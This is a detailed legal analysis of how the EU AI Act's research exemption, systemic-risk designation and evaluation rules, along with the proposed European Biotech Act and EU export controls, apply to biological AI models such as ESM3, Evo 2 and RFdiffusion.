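Data protection law has a fuller account of what counts as research. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) describes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, that list six indicators of scientific research under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including a methodical approach, verifiable results, independence and the potential to add to existing knowledge. The Board accepts that researchers may also pursue commercial interests. ESM3 would do well on this test, since its developers set out their methods and published the results in *Science*. But the guidelines interpret a different law, which does not require a "sole" purpose. A project can therefore count as scientific research under the GDPR and still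 fall outside the Article 2(6) exemption because its backers also want a product.

The exemption is also hard to apply when a developer's purpose changes. Meszaros and colleagues imagine developers who set out to build a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds halfway and finish it purely for research. It is unclear whether the original plan rules out the exemption. The reverse is more common in biology, where a model made for science turns out to have commercial value. The Act does not settle whether such a model loses its exemption, and the original intention is hard to prove or disprove years later.

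### When free release counts as placing on the market

The duties for general-purpose models fall on a provider, and a developer becomes one by placing its model on the market. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) applies "putting into service" only to AI systems, meaning models built into something people can use. A protein model that isn't part of such a system therefore falls under these duties only if its developer places it on the market.

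Free supply also counts, and Wernick and Meding note that merely offering a model for download or use over the cloud can be enough. But the supply must take place "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unclear when a supplier who charges nothing is engaged in one.

The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, gives the best available account of what counts as commercial activity. As Wernick and Meding summarise it, commercial activity means supplying goods in a business-related context. This is judged case by case from how regular the supplies are, what the product is, who the supplier is and what they intend. Non-profits can count as commercial if they operate in such a context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are not commercial activity.

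A university that posts a model's weights once, alongside a paper, looks much like the charity making an occasional supply. Wernick and Meding disagree, and want "commercial" to include any professional activity, for three reasons. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and its exception for personal, non-professional activity covers only people who use AI, not those who supply it. The first two reasons are strong for systems that public bodies use to decide on welfare or asylum, where a narrow meaning of "commercial" would leave out much of what lawmakers wanted to control, but weaker for protein model weights. The third is hard to reconcile with the Blue Guide, which exempts the occasional hobbyist supplier. Their reading would also leave the word "commercial" with almost no effect in the definition. The narrower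 reading is better for a single academic release, but no court has ruled on it.

Wernick and Meding think Article 2(6) does not protect a model whose release counts as placing on the market, because the article covers only models "put into service" and publishing a model is a different act. Recital 25 and Article 2(8) mention both placing on the market and putting into service, which suggests that lawmakers deliberately left the former out of Article 2(6). Hacker, Engel and Mauer reach the same conclusion in a 2023 paper quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, arguing that a public release probably cannot have research as its "sole purpose", since anyone can then use the model for anything.

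Meszaros and colleagues take a more lenient view, treating a model as exempt if its developers put it into service or placed it on the market solely for research. The structure of Article 2(6) gives this view some support, because it excludes the model itself from the Act, so the rules on placing models on the market would not apply either. Even so, the developer would have to show that it supplied the model only for research, which is difficult when the licence permits any use.

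### Four cases

If a university group trains a protein-design model and runs it on its own servers for its own experiments, Article 2(6) exempts both the model and its output, so the proteins the group designs are also outside the Act. Wernick and Meding think the exemption would also cover giving the model directly to a research collaborator. It may not apply if a drug company pays for the project in the hope of finding a medicine, because the purpose may then no longer be purely scientific. Losing the exemption would change little, however. The group has not placed the model on the market, so it has no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, and EFPIA expects most AI tools for drug research to fall outside the Act's high-risk category.

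If the group then posts the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that allows commercial use, as RFdiffusion's does, the exemption probably no longer applies, or is at best uncertain, because the group can no longer show that research is the model's only purpose. Its stronger argument is that a one-off academic release is not a commercial activity, so it never placed the model on the market. This argument weakens if the group keeps releasing new versions or sells a commercial edition through a spin-off company. Even if the argument fails, the group has duties only if the model is general-purpose. RFdiffusion is not, because it used far too little compute and does not produce human language. A group that also puts a demonstration on a website should take more care, because a model combined with a user interface can count as an AI system, which has its own rules.

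The research exemption probably does not apply to Evo 2 or Biohub's ESMC 6B, which are large open-weight models that non-profits released and drug companies can use commercially. Either organisation could argue that its purpose was purely scientific and that a drug company is responsible for its own later use. That argument has some force, because the exemption in Article 2(6) depends on the purpose of development and first use. But a provider that chooses a licence permitting commercial use can foresee that use and would struggle to show that research was its sole purpose. Whether the releases are commercial activity is a closer question, and a dispute would probably be decided on it. Biohub is a charity, but it also runs an online platform and has released several generations of models, which is the kind of regular, organised supply the Blue Guide associates with business. The Arc Institute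 developed Evo 2 with NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in biological computing.

A non-profit could try to strengthen its claim to the exemption under Article 2(6) with a research-only licence. However, Wernick and Meding point out that a general-purpose model with such a restriction no longer qualifies as free and open-source, so the provider would lose the lighter duties of Article 53(2). The Commission guidelines do let open-source providers add reasonable safety terms that restrict use in areas posing a significant risk to public safety, which could include a ban on designing pathogens. The open version of ESM3 switched from a more restrictive licence to the MIT licence, which undermines any claim to the exemption that the first licence supported.

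The exemption most clearly does not apply to a company that sells access to researchers, as EvolutionaryScale planned to do with ESM3. Selling access is a commercial activity, and the company developed the model at least partly to earn revenue. It makes no difference that all the customers are scientists, just as it made none for the university that bought the lung cancer tool. A free tier for academics doesn't change this either. The answer is less certain for a company that builds a tool only for laboratories and forbids every other use. Meszaros and colleagues think that private developers are not automatically disqualified and that the test is whether the activity is exclusively scientific research. Such a company could argue that it sells a scientific instrument, like a microscope. This argument would probably fail if Article 2(6) covers only in-house use, as *Internal Deployment in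 the AI Act* concludes, but no authority has tested it.

### How wide is the exemption in practice?

Some legal scholars fear that companies will use the exemption to avoid their obligations. Colonna asked in the title of a 2023 article, written before lawmakers had agreed the final text, whether the exemption was "A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?", meaning a way for developers to pick the label that brings the fewest duties. Wernick and Meding, who draw on her work, accept that any relief for academics must not let companies avoid a provider's obligations. Meszaros and colleagues worry that a company could develop a model under the guise of science and commercialise it later. They also list ways of disguising real-world testing as laboratory work, such as testing on patients outside the EU, or splitting a diagnostic platform into several models and declaring only one. They think that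 most of these would fail, because the Act also applies to systems whose outputs affect people in the EU.

Others fear that the exemption protects too little. Bizzaro and Napolitano call the exemptions incoherent and inapplicable to modern research, and argue that a research institution must ensure compliance when it releases a model as a finished product. They ask whether a model that leaves the research stage would have to be checked back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. They also predict that small research centres would suffer most because they rarely have compliance staff. Their short position paper has no worked cases, so it is better evidence of the uncertainty than of the harm. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritise enforcement against research organisations, but they expect harm earlier, when cautious university lawyers advise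 against publishing. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, already requires authors to comply with the AI Act, so the question can affect researchers who have never worked in Europe.

Hopkins argues that the exemption covers only models developed solely for scientific research, and that the largest ESM3 and many future biological models fall outside it. She is right about the largest ESM3, given its developer's commercial plans. But this narrow reading is hard to reconcile with her reassurance that the exemption would protect academic work if the Commission widened the general-purpose test, because an exemption that excludes ESM3 would also exclude much of what universities publish under permissive licences. Academics would get most of their protection from the limit to commercial activity and the light duties on open-source models.

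In a report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Ruiz Serra and colleagues find a gap between biological models' benchmark scores and their readiness for deployment, and argue that fragmented frameworks keep models at the research stage. If so, the Act has little practical effect on most biological models in research use. This broadly fits Hopkins's argument, which concerns a handful of powerful models. But maturity is not a legal test, and a model that is years from use in a hospital or factory can still be on the market in the Act's sense because its developers have put it online.

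Nearly all biological models currently fall outside the Act's model rules because they do not meet the general-purpose test. They do not need the research exemption, so companies have little reason to pass off a protein model as pure science. That would change if the Commission adopted the proposals to treat protein sequences as language or to recognise generality within biology. Which of the largest models had duties would then depend on the research exemption in Article 2(6).

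### Guidance on the exemption

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice setting out its plans for 2026, the European Commission acknowledged requests for clearer guidance on the research exemption in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, and promised to make this a priority. Many protein models are used for this kind of work. Interoperable Europe, another Commission site, reported the same requests in January 2026.

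The European Commission's overview of the AI Act now describes guidelines on general-purpose models, prohibited practices and transparency, but mentions none on the research exemptions.

Wernick and Meding want the Commission's guidance to specify when academic publication triggers duties, and whether licence terms that limit a model to research have any legal effect. Meszaros and colleagues ask for a firmer definition of scientific research and a process for deciding when a system has moved from research into use. They would also require projects with private partners to be more transparent, so that publicly funded researchers could share results with industry without letting companies use the exemption to avoid the rules. For biological models, the most useful clarification would be whether a non-profit that regularly gives away large models is engaged in a commercial activity.

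## When the EU can treat a biological model as a systemic risk

The research exemption can decide whether the AI Act covers a large biological model, but for most covered providers the requirements are paperwork. The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the model or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Recital 110 lists serious consequences for public health and safety among these risks. Qureshi and colleagues add that it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers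 to developing weapons. Lawmakers therefore had biological weapons in mind when they created the systemic-risk category.

### The presumption and the power to designate

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the required level to change as models improve.

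The Act uses training compute as a shortcut to make the test workable. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change that figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

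A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers reserve their chips before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation in advance, and the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

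The Commission's approach to these arguments would be hard to apply to biological models. It does not accept safety measures as a reason not to classify a model as a systemic risk, but it wants to know how the developer curated the training data, because that affects what the model can do. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. If a successor crossed the threshold, the Arc Institute could cite the same omission as evidence of limited capabilities, and the Commission could dismiss it as a safety measure.

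No biological model described so far is above 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | How far below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10²⁴, estimated | 4.5 times |
| ESM3, largest | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 times |
| xTrimoPGLM | About 6 × 10²³ | 17 times |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10²³ | 42 times |
| ESM3, open version | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 times |

Under the six-operations rule, a model the size of the largest ESM3 would have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. ESM3 processed 1.8 trillion, from a dataset of 771 billion. Reaching 17 trillion would take about 22 passes through that dataset, so a developer would more likely need a bigger model and more data.

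Designation is therefore the realistic way for the EU to treat current biological models as systemic risks. The European Commission says systemic risks come from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and designation exists to cover the second group. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

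*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. The panel has at most 60 members, none of whom may work for or have a contract with a provider. A simple majority must support an alert, which means 31 votes when the panel is full. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.

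The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### Only a general-purpose model can be designated

The largest ESM3 shows why the power to designate does not currently help with biological models:

1. The duties to test for and reduce systemic risk, in Article 55, apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.
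2. Article 51 admits only general-purpose AI models to that class. This condition applies to designation as well as to the compute presumption.
3. The largest ESM3 passes the compute half of the Commission's general-purpose test but not the language half, so it is not general-purpose unless the Commission makes an exception.
4. Without that exception, the Commission cannot designate ESM3, whatever evidence it has about the model's dangers.

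The scientific panel has the same difficulty. Under Article 90, it can send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. It can also ask the Commission to demand information, but only from providers of general-purpose models. A panel member worried about a protein model would first have to persuade colleagues, using public material, that the model is general-purpose.

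A genome model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would far exceed the compute threshold in Article 51, but the presumption would still not apply if the model could only do a narrow set of tasks with DNA.

Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for designating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, gives "biological sequences" as an example of a specific type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. It also gives some support to a broad reading of "general-purpose", since there would be less reason to mention sequences if no model specialising in them could qualify. But the mention still has a use on the narrow reading, which excludes such models. A chatbot that also reads and writes DNA is general-purpose because of its language abilities, and the Commission could consider its handling of DNA when deciding whether to designate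 it. The narrow reading is awkward, however, because the chatbot's provider might have to test its protein designs while the provider of a specialised model that designs proteins better would not.

### How the largest ESM3 fares under Annex XIII

If the Commission treated the largest ESM3 as general-purpose, it would have to take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The annex gives them no weights and sets no minimum score.

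| Annex XIII criterion | The largest ESM3 |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 98.5 billion |
| Quality or size of the dataset | 771 billion tokens from 2.78 billion natural proteins |
| Training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the presumption |
| Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Protein sequences, structures and function keywords |
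| Benchmarks, range of tasks without further training, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Several protein tasks without further training, but no autonomy or tools of its own |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | No public figure |
| Number of registered end-users | No public figure |

The fourth criterion is the most favourable to designation. It directs the Commission to consider state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, which suggests that the Commission could compare a protein model with other protein models. ESM3 would rank high in that comparison. Qureshi and colleagues rely on the criterion's mention of biological sequences and on peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design.

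To designate a model under Article 51, the Commission must find that it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, which are judged against the most advanced models. Those are large chatbots, which can do far more kinds of task than ESM3. The Commission would therefore have to argue that ESM3 has an equivalent impact even though its abilities are narrower. The wording "capabilities or an impact" allows this, but the Commission would need evidence that ESM3 could cause harm on a comparable scale.

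The evidence that ESM3 could ease several steps towards a biological attack is thin. Qureshi and colleagues judged this from the developer's documentation and did not measure anything. They also note that their model of an attack treats obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these remain serious obstacles. A provider challenging a designation in court would start with these weaknesses.

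The reach criteria suit open models badly. Evo 2 has been downloaded more than 100,000 times, which shows that many people are interested in it, but a download does not create a registered user, and one person may download a model many times. Anyone can also copy the file and pass it on. An open protein model could therefore be widely used without coming close to the 10,000 registered business users that trigger the presumption. The Commission could still rely on the other criteria. One of the outside studies released by the Joint Research Centre examines reach as a sign of systemic risk.

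### What the provider of a designated model would have to do

A designated provider would keep the ordinary duties and gain those in Article 55. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires it to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

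The effect would depend on how the provider releases the model. Qureshi and colleagues expect the typical safety measure to be limiting who can use the model. Biohub could do this for the largest ESM3 through its online interface. The Arc Institute could still evaluate Evo 2 and report incidents, but it could not add filters to copies that other people hold. Protecting the weights from theft would also make little sense, since anyone can download them. The institute would also lose the lighter documentation duties for open-source models.

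If the Commission designated the largest ESM3 as a systemic risk, the designation would probably not cover the open version. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after its main training run as further development of the same model, so the designation would cover fine-tuned or updated versions of the largest ESM3. The open version is a separate model because it had its own training run. The Commission would have to designate it separately, and the case for doing so would be much weaker because the open version was trained with 400 times less compute.

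Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter sets out "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks (European Commission, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that sign the code write a safety framework, analyse the risks before release and report the results to the AI Office. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

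The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The biological risk includes making an attack significantly easier to carry out and making its effects significantly worse. Hopkins argues that chatbots mainly threaten to make attacks easier, while biological models mainly threaten to make their effects worse. The Code's description of the risk therefore fits biological models well, although the Act does not require their providers to assess it.

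### Do evaluations built for chatbots fit a protein model?

The European Commission has begun to buy its own tests. In February 2026, its AI Office chose the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to develop evaluations of biological threats over three years, according to SecureBio (2026). SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that monitors how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio will supply existing tests, design new ones, measure how human experts perform and build software to run the tests consistently.

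SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test uses practical questions to measure whether a chatbot can give expert-level advice to a researcher struggling with laboratory work on viruses. The test cannot show how dangerous ESM3 is, because ESM3 cannot read the questions. Comparing ESM3 with human experts also works poorly, because no virologist writes a new protein of several hundred amino acids from memory. A better comparison would be with the tools that a skilled attacker already has. If ESM3 were barely better at a dangerous task than the freely available RFdiffusion, restricting ESM3 would achieve little.

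A suitable evaluation would have to test the model's predictions and designs. For example, evaluators could check how accurately it predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and whether inexpensive fine-tuning restores knowledge that its developers removed from the training data. Computer scores would be only a partial guide. The Arc Institute was able to make its virus designs in the laboratory because they infect only bacteria. Nobody could responsibly do the same with a human pathogen, so evaluators would have to use harmless stand-ins and estimate how well the results apply to the pathogen.

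SecureBio's contract allows for such work, since part of the job is to fill gaps in the coverage of biological threats. But the consortium's task is to support enforcement of the Act, which currently gives the AI Office little reason to spend the money on protein models.

Existing practice for chatbots also has weaknesses. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Providers have also focused on ordinary public release and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users more capable or less restricted versions. The AI Office has little insight into how companies track and respond to warning signs before and after release.

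The report makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, separate evaluations of trusted access, and a defined response for each level of dangerous capability. Some of the nine depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

GovAI's concern about trusted access applies readily to biological models, because Biohub gives approved researchers access with fewer filters and Google DeepMind gives AlphaFold 3's weights to academics who apply. An evaluation of Biohub's filtered public platform would not show what its approved users can do. The recommendations on monitoring after release are harder to apply, since most biological models have open weights and their developers cannot observe how people use them. Almost all the useful evaluation of open-weight models therefore has to happen before release.

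### Enforcement dates and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. In between, most of the relevant providers signed the Code and began to implement it, according to the Commission's help page on its enforcement powers.

The grace period until 2 August 2027, for models already on the market before August 2025, would cover Evo 2 and ESMC 6B as well as ESM3. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, and EvolutionaryScale first offered ESMC 6B through its online interface in December 2024, although Biohub published the weights only in May 2026. If the Commission designated one of these models in early 2027, the grace period would be hard to reconcile with its guidelines, which start the stricter duties on the day the provider hears of the decision. The grace period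 should prevail, since it is in the Act and the guidelines are not binding.

The July 2026 amendments, adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and known as the Digital Omnibus, left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII as they were. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the rules for models. Three other changes affect general-purpose models:

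- The Commission can no longer make a code of practice binding across the EU through an implementing act. The recitals add that following a code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies.
- The AI Office must receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure.
- The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If ESM3 became general-purpose, this could bring Biohub's online platform under the Office as well.

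The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also lets companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model complain if they believe its provider has broken the rules. A biosecurity researcher who is worried about a protein model can use the channel only if the model is general-purpose and they build an AI system on it.

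Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. None of the biological models in the table above used enough compute to be listed on that basis, and their providers have no duty to notify the Commission. A biological model of this size could be listed only by designation. In 2026, Qureshi and colleagues still treated a designation of ESM3 as a proposal, and the Commission has not changed the guidelines that impede it.

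### Designating ESM3 under a broad reading

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term. The Commission would first interpret "significant generality" and "distinct tasks" in Article 3(63) to include a wide range of tasks within biology. It would then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), publish the decision and inform the provider. They would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines soon afterwards to match the decision. Hopkins suggests the Commission could instead start by accepting protein sequences as a language under the existing criterion.

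This route is fast because the Commission needs no approval from Parliament or the member states. But the Commission would have to depart from the guidelines it published in 2025, and EU courts expect an institution that does this to give reasons and to treat similar cases alike. The exception for unusually general models in paragraph 20 would provide a reason. Equal treatment would be harder to show, because the Commission would have to explain why it designated ESM3 and not Evo 2, which took about twice as much compute and has freely available weights.

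Biohub could also argue that ESM3 is not general-purpose and that, even if it is, nobody has shown that its impact matches that of the most advanced models. The Commission would have to win on both points in the same case. If a court ruled that protein models are not general-purpose, the Commission could not use this route for any of them. It would be wiser to revise the guidelines first, commission an evaluation designed for protein models and then choose the strongest case, although this would take longer and the main advantage of this remedy is speed.

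### Amending Article 51

Alternatively, the EU could adopt the amendment that Qureshi and colleagues propose, which would let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria. The Digital Omnibus gives an idea of how long that would take. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force in July 2026. That was quick for EU legislation, partly because a deadline for high-risk systems was approaching. The Omnibus would have been a natural opportunity to change Article 51.

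The Commission can adjust the compute threshold and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, but it cannot remove the condition that a model must be general-purpose, because that condition is in the article itself.

Amending Article 51 alone would not bring specialised biological models under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. The Act defines systemic risk and high-impact capabilities by reference to general-purpose models, and the duties in Article 55, the scientific panel's alerts and the Commission's investigative powers all apply to those models or their providers. Lawmakers would have to change each of these provisions or create a separate class for specialised models with dangerous capabilities.

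If lawmakers removed the general-purpose condition, they would also need a new limit on which models the rules cover. The condition currently excludes weather models, chess programs and thousands of scientific tools. Without it, the Commission could in principle designate any large model that met enough of the criteria in Annex XIII, and developers could not easily predict which ones it would choose. Lawmakers could limit the rules to models that substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but the Commission would then need a way to test for this, and no such evaluation yet exists for protein models.

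A class based on dangerous capabilities could also include small models, which a compute threshold misses. RFdiffusion outperformed the middle-sized ESM3 at one design task with far less compute, so a small university model could be among the more dangerous ones. Its developers might then have to meet requirements for adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity that lawmakers wrote with the largest AI companies in mind, unless the research exemption applied.

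## Other EU law that touches biological models

The European Commission has taken a first step towards regulating specialised biological models outside the AI Act. In December 2025 it proposed a European Biotech Act, a regulation meant mainly to make the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive. Chapter VIII deals with misuse and would create a group of experts to monitor biological models that the AI Act does not cover. EU export controls on items with both civilian and military uses, and EU safety rules for medical products built on a model, already apply to some developers.

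### Products of concern

Chapter VIII of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would restrict "biotechnology products of concern". Article 2 defines these as goods, services or technology, "including software", that result from applying science and technology to living organisms or to their parts, products or models. They must also have significant potential for misuse and appear in Annex I. The recitals give as examples certain genetic "sequences of concern" and the benchtop machines that can make them. These machines make DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user does not have to order from a company that might question the order.

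Only people with a legitimate need, such as scientists working for peaceful purposes, could obtain or use a listed product. Under recital 92, suppliers should not make these products available to the general public.

| Who | What they would have to do |
|---|---|
| Companies that supply listed products | Check each customer's identity, affiliation and intended use, refuse and report suspicious orders, keep records for three years |
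| Universities, laboratories and other non-commercial suppliers | The same, except when sharing within one legal entity |
| Online marketplaces | Look for suspicious orders, refuse them and report them |
| Suppliers of benchtop synthesisers | Include a mechanism that screens for sequences of concern |

Companies and marketplaces would have 24 hours to report a suspicious order to a national contact point with links to the police. Warning signs include delivery to a home address, cash payment for an expensive item and an intended use that does not match the customer's job. A supplier that has checked a customer within the past five years could skip the full check, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

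Each member state would set its own penalties. For intentional or negligent breaches, it could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission justifies the chapter partly by the differences between national screening rules, but enforcement could still vary between countries because there is no minimum fine.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls checking DNA orders a critical point of control, because synthesis turns a digital design into physical material. RAND also explains that voluntary screening is fragile because each company pays for its own checks, while the security benefits go to society as a whole.

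### Could a model, its weights or its outputs be on the list?

The definition is arguably wide enough to include an AI model, since it mentions software and Evo 2 learned from the DNA of living organisms. The word "models" in the definition refers to models of organisms, not to AI models as such, so it supports this reading less than it seems to.

The duties apply only to items listed in Annex I, however, so fitting the definition is not enough. The examples in the recitals are genetic sequences and machines, and duties such as recording the quantities ordered and watching for unusual labelling suit goods that a supplier ships. Articles 52 and 53 cover AI models separately, which would be largely unnecessary if the Commission had meant to treat models as products of concern. As proposed, the screening duties therefore apply to synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it, not to a model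 or its weights.

The Commission could change this later, because Article 43 lets it add new categories to Annex I by delegated act. The supplier of a listed model would have to identify every recipient, even when supplying it for free, because "making available" includes free supply and, unlike in the AI Act, does not require a commercial activity. If Annex I listed Evo 2's weights, the Arc Institute could no longer offer them to anonymous users in the EU, and people who already had a copy could keep using it only if they had a legitimate need. Google DeepMind gives AlphaFold 3's weights to academics who apply, which is much closer to what the proposal would require.

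A developer could challenge such a listing in court. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, and the developer could argue that restricting AI models is a political choice for Parliament and the Council, especially when the regulation otherwise only provides for monitoring them.

To produce a protein designed with ESM3, a user has to translate the design into DNA and have that DNA made. Recital 97 applies the customer check to stand-alone nucleic acid sequences "in synthetic form", which most naturally means physical molecules. On that reading, someone could share a design as a file without any check, but a supplier would have to check a customer who ordered DNA containing a sequence of concern. The word "technology" in the definition might allow the Commission to list digital sequences too. That would raise the question of how to treat public databases,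 which already hold the genomes of many dangerous viruses.

How well screening would work on AI designs depends partly on how the annex defines a sequence of concern. Software that screens for close matches to known toxins could miss a toxin redesigned to differ from them as much as ESM3's fluorescent protein differs from natural ones. The Commission could issue guidance on the criteria under Article 54, and it could update the annex as design tools improve.

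### Monitoring without duties for developers

Article 52 would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity of up to 25 independent experts appointed by the Commission. They would monitor the capabilities and risks of "AI models in biological applications" throughout the models' life cycle. They would also help write guidance on responsible development and advise on changes to Annex I.

Recital 102 uses the term for models that the AI Act does not cover, and recital 103 includes both specialised tools and "more general models trained on large datasets of biological sequences". RFdiffusion fits the description of a specialised tool, while ESM3 and Evo 2 fit that of the more general models. The Commission therefore seems to have drafted the proposal assuming that models like ESM3 fall outside the AI Act, five months after it published its guidelines on general-purpose models. This supports the narrow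 reading of "general-purpose", although a recital in a proposal has no legal force and recital 103 names no model.

If the group has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act poses "biological systemic risk", it must alert the Commission and the member states. Half of the members, or 13 people in a full group, can start an alert. If the AI Act covers the model, the group must instead inform the Act's scientific panel, which can then alert the AI Office. Experts worried about ESM3 could therefore report their concerns whether or not the model is general-purpose. The group and the panel could still disagree about which of them was responsible, and the proposal has no procedure for settling that.

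An alert would place no obligations on the developer. Article 53 requires the Commission and member states to take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks", but it sets no deadline and gives them no specific power to demand documents, test the model or restrict its release. The fines would not apply to the developer either, since they punish breaches of duties that developers of AI models do not have. The Commission could respond by strengthening biodefence or proposing new legislation, both of which Article 53 mentions, or by trying to add the model to Annex I.

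Article 2 also does not define "biological systemic risk", and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is a poor substitute because it refers only to general-purpose models. Article 53 cites the wrong paragraph for the alert, one about dialogue between scientists, industry and security bodies. Parliament and the Council can easily correct the reference, but to define the term they would have to decide how serious and how likely a harm must be to justify an alert.

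Even so, a standing body that studied protein models could supply the evidence needed for any later duties. Other parts of the regulation would promote the same technology, for example by supporting shared datasets for developing AI in health biotechnology.

### Where the proposal stands

Chapter VIII does not bind anyone yet. Health ministers held a first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions on regulation*. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) confirm that the position ministers adopted that day was on a companion directive, which covers genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

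The Council therefore had not yet agreed any amendments to the regulation, on AI models or anything else. The background note for the debate, the Council of the EU's *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), was about how to boost health biotechnology, which suggests that misuse was not the ministers' main concern. Parliament's work on the proposal was still to come in April, when Amand-Eeckhout (2026) summarised it for Parliament's research service in *European biotech act*.

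Lawmakers also have less analysis to work from than usual. The Commission skipped a formal impact assessment because it considered the matter politically urgent, according to its staff document *European Biotech Act* (2026), published five months after the proposal. About 100 people attended a biosecurity workshop for one of the supporting studies in early 2026, but the Commission had already written the chapter by then.

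### Export controls

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, already in force, requires a licence to export listed dual-use items from the EU, including software and "technology" (specific information needed to develop, produce or use listed goods). Sending a file electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export, as does making it available online to people there. A laboratory in Paris that posts model weights for worldwide download is exporting them, but under the list it needs a licence only if the weights are a controlled item.

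The list has no entry for the weights of biological models. Its biological entries cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, genetic material from them, and equipment such as fermenters and DNA synthesisers. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* includes peptide synthesisers, machines that make short proteins, among the latest additions. Another entry covers software for listed DNA synthesisers that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. Evo 2 can design sequences but does not operate a synthesiser, so it falls outside this entry. A company that built Evo 2 into the software of a listed machine might need a licence.

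Weights might also count as technology, since they store information that could help someone make a listed pathogen or toxin. But the controls cover only information that is peculiarly responsible for the listed item's controlled characteristics. A model trained on billions of ordinary proteins does not meet that condition, whereas one fine-tuned on a listed virus to predict which changes make the virus more dangerous might, and so might the designs it produces.

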